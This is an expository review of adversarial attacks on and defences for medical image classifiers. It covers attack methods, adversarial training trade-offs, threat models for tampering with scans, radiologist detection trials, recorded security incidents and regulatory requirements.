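# Adversarial robustness of medical image classifiers: threat models, the cost in clean accuracy, and whether natural-image defences transfer

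## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and what is different about medical scans

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training on scans that doctors have labelled. Someone who knows how such a network computes its scores can change an image too slightly for a person to notice and make the network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. They first described this weakness in 2013, in classifiers of everyday photographs.

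Classifiers of medical scans have the same weakness, and their wrong answer may be a missed tumour. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. This works up to a point, but networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Computer scientists developed nearly all of these methods on photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, which are plentiful and usually harmless to mislabel. Clinical scans are scarce, and losing a few percentage points of accuracy can mean missed disease, so the gains in robustness and losses in accuracy measured on photographs may not carry over to scans.

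### What a classifier outputs and how to score it

For a yes-or-no question, the output is one number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of disease. The manufacturer or hospital sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every scan that scores above it. When there are several possible diagnoses, the network returns a probability for each, and these add up to 1. Its answer is the diagnosis with the highest probability.

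Accuracy, the share of scans a program classifies correctly, is misleading when disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate but useless. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is zero, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, is 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. With two classes, it is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 50%, the same as random guessing. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) therefore used balanced accuracy on MedMNIST, a public collection of small, standardised medical image datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others.

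Medical papers also report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing the AUC doesn't require a threshold, which is convenient but also a limitation, because a hospital has to use one. Under attack, the AUC can fall well below 0.5 because the attacker lowers the scores of diseased cases and raises those of healthy ones.

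A defence that lowers accuracy by three percentage points on the 1,000 X-rays produces 30 more errors. Accuracy is the same whether these are 30 extra false alarms among the 950 healthy people or 30 more missed cases among the 50 people with pneumonia.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual definition: an image x + δ is adversarial if

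f(x + δ) ≠ y and d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

where δ is the perturbation, d is some measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. The most common distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, so papers write ε in steps of 1/255 of the intensity range. With ε = 8/255, a pixel at level 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every pixel in the image may move at once. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which permits a few large changes as long as the total stays small.

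The budget is one part of a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal may be to cause any misclassification or a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and must either send the model many images and observe its outputs, or use a surrogate model to craft examples that may also fool the target.

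Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified limiting the largest pixel change by the precision of the image file. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to them. The limits now in common use, 4/255 and 8/255, are too large for that argument to cover. They rest on a rougher judgement that people looking at a photograph will not notice the change, or at least will not change their minds about what it shows.

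### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one, each by the full ε. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the mean absolute weight is 0.001 and ε is 1/255, the score shifts by 50,176 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.2. For a 32 × 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, the shift is about 0.004. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 0.2 moves a borderline scan from a 50% probability of disease to 55%. With ε = 8/255, the shift on the larger image is about 1.6 and the probability rises to 83%, compared with about 51% on the smaller image.

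Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight in the larger image has magnitude 0.001 and each pixel moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift is around 0.0009, about 224 times smaller than the deliberate one. Good performance on noisy scans is therefore weak evidence that a classifier resists attack.

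The comparison between image sizes makes the strong assumption that the weight per pixel stays fixed. In a larger version of the same scan, more pixels cover the same organ, and training can spread the same evidence over them with smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to the increase in pixels, the shift does not grow. The calculation explains how high resolution could make a classifier more fragile, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does in practice.

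Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that premise by computing exactly where a network's response bends between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lay on different linear pieces, and the response bent more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The linear argument is exact for linear models and an intuition with a known flaw for deep networks, though the attack derived from it still works.

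### From one step to four attacks

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Training a network means reducing its loss, L, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and the standard training software can compute it in one pass. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget:

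x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights. For logistic regression this is the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a big budget, though people can still read the digits. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

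In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Where a pixel has drifted more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
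5. Repeat from step 2, commonly for 10 to 100 rounds.

In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y))], where Π is the projection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of five images from two small datasets. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that PGD is about as good as any attack that uses only gradients. Five images are little evidence for a general claim, but the conjecture has been useful enough that PGD is still the default.

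A careless researcher can run PGD with weak settings and report a strong defence. Some defences also distort the gradient without making the model harder to fool, a failure known as gradient masking. AutoAttack addresses both problems by running four attacks in sequence with no tuning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists them as two variants of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size; targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class; and Square, which alters square patches at random and uses only the model's output scores. Square is a black-box attack that needs no gradient, so masking does not stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

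*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a small demonstration on 50 test photographs. A well-known adversarially trained model classified 92% of them correctly before any attack, 58% under ordinary PGD, and 52% after just the two APGD attacks. Every robust accuracy in the literature is likewise an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

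### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average (E) over the training data. In practice, for each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation.

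If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within ε could succeed. But PGD only approximates this maximum and cannot rule out a perturbation within ε that causes a higher loss, so the protection is empirical rather than proven.

The robustness gained from adversarial training also applies to one threat model. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) used ℓ2 attacks on a model that had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It classified 45.7% of the images correctly, compared with 66% for an undefended network.

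Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples three years before Mądry's group, giving equal weight to clean and attacked images. On handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% under FGSM and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean images, so adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy when the task is easy enough. PGD training was much less successful on harder images. The best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks, and they found that robust networks need far more capacity than ordinary ones.

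TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the balance between the two goals explicit. As Mouton and colleagues write it, the loss for one image is

CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*))

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary training loss on the clean image, and it is small when the network gives the true label a high probability. In the second term, δ* is the perturbation that PGD has found, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the network's output on the attacked image matches its output on the clean one. The true label does not appear in this term, so it rewards matching outputs whether or not they are correct. The parameter β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and β = 0 is ordinary training.

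In theory, a larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. As they raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% at β = 3 and fell to 70.69% by β = 6, so raising β from 3 to 6 reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness. The best value for the older WideResNet design is 5, so the best β depends on the network, and there is little reason to expect a value tuned on photographs to be right for scans.

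### The photograph benchmarks

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten equally common classes such as frog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually feed them to networks at 224 × 224 pixels.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published defences for these datasets, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation inside the model, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, which have lowered some scores. The robust accuracy of MeanSparse,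 a 2024 model, fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% after an attack built for it.

Early robust models lost a lot of clean accuracy. Fischer and Alemi put the loss at 8.2 points for Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, which scored 87.3% compared with 95.5% under normal training. For an ImageNet network of the same period, clean accuracy fell from 78.81% to 62.32%. Scores have risen a good deal since.

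| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | Leaderboard's top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Wu and colleagues (2025, not on the leaderboard) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
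| | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| | Leaderboard's top entry | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Hybrids that blend a robust network with an undefended one have the highest clean accuracies among robust models on RobustBench. The best hybrid on CIFAR-10 has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, and the best on ImageNet has 81.48% and 58.50%. The leaderboard omits some results, such as those of *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which used a very large network and around a billion training images to raise the ImageNet robust accuracy record by 11.4 points, to about 71%.

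The gap of about one point in the table, 93.68% against 94.78%, understates the loss in clean accuracy, because the undefended model is old and fairly small while the top robust model is much bigger and trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 RobustBench models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. At the ℓ∞ budgets above, the robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate, because about half the pairings use a related architecture where no clean score has been published for the exact one. Only two of the robust models beat their counterparts, both by less than half a point. For photographs, these results contradict Dong and colleagues' statement that adversarial training generally preserves performance on clean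 inputs.

### How scans differ from photographs

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as 50,000 real ones. BreastMNIST, the ultrasound set in MedMNIST, has 780 images. Dong and colleagues attribute the shortage to privacy rules, the cost of collecting scans and the rarity of some conditions. Rarity also makes the classes unbalanced, whereas CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. If a training method slightly lowers overall accuracy, most of the loss may fall on the rare class, which is usually the disease.

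Labels are also less certain for medical scans than for photographs of everyday objects such as trucks. Radiologists disagree about faint shadows on a lung, and many large collections take their labels from written reports by automatic text search. In principle, wrong labels harm adversarial training more than ordinary training, because the min-max formula trains the model to predict the recorded label at every point within ε of the image. The harm should be smaller in TRADES, where only the first term uses the label.

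Medical scans also differ from photographs in the size of the target. A dog fills much of a photograph, but the diagnostic region of a scan often covers only a few pixels, as Dong and colleagues note. A lung nodule 30 pixels across on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide shrinks to about three pixels at 224 × 224, and to half a pixel at 32 × 32, the size at which Mouton and colleagues ran their MedMNIST experiments. A perturbation of 8/255 cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but it could erase a lesion that differs from the surrounding tissue by only a few grey levels. The correct label for the altered scan would then be unclear, and a model that changes its answer may not be making a mistake.

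Scans also vary less than photographs, which differ in angle, distance and background. Every frontal chest X-ray shows the same organs in roughly the same places. This similarity could make the task learnable from fewer images, but it could also help an attacker, since a pattern that works on one patient's scan is more likely to work on another's. Some training methods for photographs are also unsuitable for scans. Flipping images left to right is routine on CIFAR-10, but flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

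The last differences are resolution and intensity range. A digital chest X-ray has several million pixels and a mammogram often has more, compared with 1,024 in a CIFAR image, so researchers shrink the scans first in nearly every experiment. Shrinking changes what the model can detect and, if the linear argument applies here, how easily an attacker can change its score.

CT scanners record about 4,096 levels of density, not 256, on a scale (Hounsfield units) where fat sits near −100 and muscle near 50. If a researcher maps the whole scale onto the range from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 128 units, close to the difference between fat and muscle. Radiologists usually view a narrower window, perhaps 400 units wide for the abdomen, and within that window 8/255 is about 12.5 units. Two CT experiments with the same ε can therefore differ tenfold in the physical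 change they allow.

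## Who could alter a scan, and what incidents and reader trials show

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to alter the image before the classifier reads it. A hospital scan passes through several computers first. The scanner's workstation sends the scan across the hospital network in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a central archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Radiologists open it from the archive on their own workstations, and some hospitals also upload it to the company that runs the classifier. Doctors outside hospitals may take a photograph themselves and send it straight to an insurer with a claim.

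### Four possible attackers

A doctor seeking payment has the easiest access, because the doctor both takes the picture and sends it. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagined an American insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the need for it. A dishonest dermatologist could add a perturbation to photographs of harmless moles and collect the fee for removing them. As evidence of the motive, they cite a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

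Such a doctor would probably not have the insurer's model and would learn only whether each claim succeeded, so they would have to generate the perturbation using a surrogate model. Other frauds are much easier. The doctor can bill for a more expensive service than the one performed (upcoding), which requires no image. They can also send a photograph of another patient's melanoma, or photograph the same mole from several angles and submit the worst-looking one.

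An insurer has the opposite motive. Finlayson and colleagues describe a possible rule under which insurers must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). An insurer could perturb the images of mild cases so that fewer patients qualify, but only if the images passed through its systems before reaching the classifier. It might know the model well, having chosen or paid for it. But insurers can already cut costs by rejecting claims or asking for more paperwork, which takes less effort and carries less legal risk than tampering with medical records.

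A company testing a cancer drug has a financial motive to make tumours appear to shrink on scans. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.67 billion for the median revenue of a cancer drug four years after approval. A company can already cheat by leaving out patients who did badly or by inventing data. If a regulator accepted a classifier's measurements as the result of a trial, the company could also perturb the scans taken after treatment while it, or a contractor, was collecting them from hospitals. The regulator would probably have to name the model in advance so that every trial used the same one, which could give the company nearly white-box access.

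The fourth attacker is an intruder in the hospital network. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) list motives ranging from ending a politician's career with a false cancer diagnosis to murdering a patient by hiding a real cancer. They also describe a new kind of ransom, in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. Patients could also alter their own scans, for example by adding a small brain haemorrhage to claim on disability insurance.

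With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested how hard it was to intercept its CT scans. One night they waited for cleaning staff to open the doors, then hid a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, on the cable between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it from the waiting room 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the scanner sent the images over the network twice, once unencrypted and once over a nominally secure connection that still left the contents readable. Within ten minutes the device had also captured the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The archive's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its customers do not turn encryption on.

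An attacker with access to that cable, or to the archive itself, can reach every scan, while a single radiologist's workstation gives access only to some. This access doesn't automatically include the classifier's weights, unless the classifier runs on a hospital computer that the attacker has also broken into. Someone with this much access also has simpler options, such as locking the archive and demanding a ransom, or swapping the names on two patients' scans. Anyone who can alter a scan on its way to the classifier may also be able to alter the classifier's answer on its way back, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

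### The argument from money and weak systems

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks, partly because of the money involved. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they expect insurers and regulators to rely increasingly on algorithms to decide what to pay for and what to approve. Anyone who can secretly control the output of those algorithms can redirect a lot of money.

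*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) also notes that doctors already shape the data that insurers' software receives. The website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen it to influence the insurer's decision. Using a computer program to search for the best-paying combination would be a fairly small extension of this practice. Perturbing an image would be a larger one, and Finlayson and colleagues accept that it would be overt fraud.

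The second half of the argument is about technical weaknesses. Experts often disagree about the right diagnosis, so an attacker who perturbs only borderline cases is unlikely to be caught by an audit. Hospitals take scans in standard positions at standard exposures, so a perturbation does not have to keep working when the angle and lighting change, as one on a road sign would. Most of the successful published classifiers start from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet, which makes it easier to build a good surrogate. Hospitals are also slow to update software. In 2013, most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978, although its replacement came out in 1990.

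Sending in somebody else's scan is easy, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that a swapped scan is easier to catch than a perturbed one. Retinas, chest X-rays and patches of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each new image with earlier ones from the same patient, and search everything it has received for images that appear under two names. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it shows the right patient. The researchers therefore expect an arms race in which fraudsters first submit pictures of other people's moles, insurers start checking identity, and the remaining fraudsters turn to perturbations.

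If that is the main danger, the best defence may not involve the classifier. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner or camera store a hash of each image when it is captured. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code, so an investigator can later check whether the classifier received the original image. This check cannot detect manipulation before capture, such as an ophthalmologist sticking a specially designed patch on the camera lens, or a doctor taking ten photographs and submitting the most useful one.

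The argument depends on insurers and regulators using image classifiers as gatekeepers. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, said he could find no examples of such use and that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic yet. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest worry about machine learning in health care, he answered "Nowhere close!" and ranked distribution shift, bias and overdiagnosis above them. His forecast of gatekeeping by classifiers has since come partly true in dentistry, where companies such as Overjet sell American insurers software that checks the X-rays submitted with claims. A dentist claiming payment for a crown is now in much the same position as the hypothetical dermatologist.

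### Why such attacks may be unlikely

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, consider white-box attacks unlikely in medicine because vendors tell their customers very little about how their products work. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, also consider black-box attacks the realistic case. Attacking a model without access to it is harder, but attacks developed on a surrogate model often succeed. They succeed more often when the surrogate closely resembles the target, and Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks were considerably weaker when the two models had different training data.

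A deeper objection is that hardly anyone who wants a classifier to fail needs an invisible perturbation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling case. The usual example at the time was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads. They pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no expertise and works every time.

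Their criticism applies to the dermatologist as well. The insurance company's auditor sees only the submitted photograph and has no original to compare it to. The photograph therefore only has to look like an ordinary picture of that patient's mole, which is a much looser requirement than staying within 8/255 of another picture. The dermatologist could change the lighting, rotate the camera, or crop or slightly blur the image. Adversarial training against small ℓ∞ perturbations may do little against these changes. So even if Finlayson and colleagues are right about the motive, the usual threat model covers only one way to act on it, and probably not the most convenient one.

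Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. If the insurer's classifier wrongly calls 10% of harmless moles malignant, a dermatologist who submits 1,000 of them unaltered can bill for about 100 operations. If the insurer switches to an adversarially trained model that makes this mistake 13% of the time, the defence makes the easiest fraud more profitable, because the dermatologist can now bill for about 130.

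The same reasoning gives a rough test of when a defence is worth its clean-accuracy cost. Suppose it lowers accuracy on clean images by c points and raises accuracy on attacked images by g points. If attackers alter a share p of all images, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

p · g > (1 − p) · c, or p > c / (c + g)

If a defence lowers accuracy on clean scans by 3 points and raises it on attacked scans by 50, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of scans attacked, p, is above 3/53, or 5.7%, which is about one scan in 18. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for a defence called ALP, which beat an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Hospitals are unlikely to face attacks nearly that often, but an insurer checking claims from a dishonest clinic might.

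This test counts every error equally, but an attacker can choose the victim, whereas ordinary mistakes fall on patients more or less by chance. Someone who wants to hide one politician's tumour cannot wait for the classifier to miss it by accident, though that person also has all the intruder's other options. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the rest of the paper on a related point. He argued that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that developers should weigh clean accuracy against robustness by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

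The last objection is that a doctor may look at the image. A small perturbation leaves the scan looking the same, so if the X-ray shows an obvious mass and the software reports a healthy lung, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the software. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that this mismatch could make invisible noise easy for an expert to catch. The radiologist's review would be a weaker safeguard in borderline cases, where the radiologist has no firm opinion to compare with the classifier's, and it offers no protection when nobody looks at the image. In April 2018, the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, authorised the first classifier that can diagnose eye disease without a clinician reading the image. An insurer's automatic claims check would also run without a clinician.

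### Trials in which radiologists read altered scans

Radiologists are less help against an attacker who adds a tumour to the scan or removes one. An adversarial perturbation makes a classifier misread the image, but a classifier that reports cancer when given a convincing fake tumour has read a false image correctly. Adversarial training cannot fix that, because a perfectly robust classifier would give the same answer. The two trials below therefore show how well doctors can catch tampering, but provide little evidence about robustness to small perturbations.

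Mirsky and colleagues altered CT scans of the lungs with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of neural networks, one that produces fake images and one that is trained to tell them from real ones. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and fills it in to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one version to add cancers, using nodules 10 to 16 mm across, and another to remove cancers, using tiny harmless nodules. The training data came from 888 public scans, and each version took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

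Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that any were fake. The program had added cancers to 30 scans and removed cancers from another 30. Of the remaining 20, ten showed real cancers and ten were healthy. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added cancers and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with cancers removed. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so carelessness does not explain the result. A classifier that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition was wrong on all 30 scans with added cancers and on 26 of the 30 with cancers removed.

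These figures come from the table of results by patient. The paper's text gives somewhat higher success rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, but the conclusion is the same.

In a second trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed. (The results section gives 70% and 90%, apparently with the classifier counted as a fourth reader.) These percentages are imprecise because there were only five scans of each kind, but the warning evidently helped more with added cancers than with removed ones, probably because a radiologist can examine a suspicious nodule but doesn't know where to look for one that has been removed.

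Crude fakes were much easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues simply pasted real tumours into healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes, but also called three of ten real scans fake. Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, so today's fakes could well be harder to spot. But the radiologists in the trial had only the scan. In a hospital they would often have earlier scans and a medical history, and a surgeon would usually want a biopsy before removing part of a lung.

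Zhou and colleagues ran a larger study on mammograms, using 4,346 images from 1,284 women. They trained a classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.82, and then used GANs to insert or remove cancerous tissue. Among images the classifier originally got right, the alterations changed its answer in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%). Removing a cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one did so in 209 of 319. Part of this gap may reflect the classifier's bias towards "healthy", since it missed 30 of the 74 real cancers in the unaltered images.

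Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and said whether each was real, without having to make a diagnosis. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake counterpart and the difference between them, and then judged 440 new images.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
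|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Reader 5 was close to guessing, and Reader 2 was not much better. Training clearly helped Reader 3. Reader 2 also caught more fakes after training, but mainly by calling more images fake. Experience made no obvious difference.

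Even Reader 4, the best of the five, would raise mostly false alarms in a clinic, because almost no images there would be fake, whereas half of those in the study were. If one of 10,000 mammograms were altered, Reader 4 would have about a 70% chance of catching it but would also raise around 600 false alarms. A screening programme could not investigate them all, and staff would stop taking the alarms seriously.

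Researchers disagree about which kind of tampering is more likely. Bortsova and colleagues expect attackers to prefer small perturbations, because image generators are hard to train and control, while bounded noise is sure to leave the image looking real. Zhou and colleagues worry more about changes to content, which can fool both the doctor and the classifier. The answer probably depends on who reads the scan. An attacker has no need to add a fake tumour if only a classifier reads it, but a small perturbation does little to fool a radiologist.

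Neither trial tested the case that matters most for small perturbations, in which a radiologist reads a normal-looking scan alongside a classifier's wrong answer. The radiologist would plausibly notice the error, but these studies provide no evidence of that.

### The incident record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using adversarial examples against an imaging classifier in clinical use, and no confirmed case of a criminal adding or removing signs of disease in a patient's scan the way Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, and the public record looks much the same now.

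Break-ins and exposed archives are well documented. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers reachable from the internet with a quick search. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Northeast Radiology, an American chain of imaging centres, reported that intruders had accessed images on its archive server between April 2019 and January 2020. It notified 298,532 patients and agreed in 2025 to pay $350,000 to settle a federal investigation. In February 2025, the security company Forescout described malware that was disguised as a Philips DICOM viewer and gave attackers remote control of the victim's computer.

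These cases show that outsiders can reach medical images, but not that they can alter the images unnoticed, since a server that lets a stranger download a scan may not let the stranger replace it. As far as anyone can tell, criminals have so far wanted data to sell or systems to hold to ransom.

The lack of reported attacks offers little reassurance about small perturbations, because anyone would be unlikely to notice one. The altered scan looks normal, and the wrong answer looks like one of the many mistakes that classifiers make anyway. Mirsky and colleagues noted that DICOM files can carry a digital signature, which would expose any change, but they had never seen an archive use the feature. Without a signature or a hash, a hospital that suspected tampering would have trouble proving it. An insurer that caught a doctor altering scans would probably call it billing fraud and might never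 publish the technical details.

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. A large fraud would leave traces outside the images, such as a clinic removing far more moles than its neighbours, and investigators already catch people that way. A single altered scan could easily go unnoticed. Finlayson makes a comparison with pacemakers, which researchers had known how to hack for more than a decade, though few people had felt motivated to do it.

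### What regulators ask for

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security weaknesses. The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity, issued in September 2023 and updated in June 2025, advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data passing through it. This assumption covers the attack that used a Raspberry Pi on the cable, and the natural defences against such an attack are encryption and digital signatures.

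The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists adversarial examples among the threats that manufacturers should consider, along with poisoned training data and stolen models. It uses the term "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but companies that ignore it can expect questions when they apply for authorisation.

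Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to unauthorised outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article names explicitly. A medical classifier counts as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an independent body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic imaging software. The wording about unauthorised outsiders fits the intruder better than the dermatologist, who is entitled to submit images, but the duty to deal with adversarial examples applies whoever sends them.

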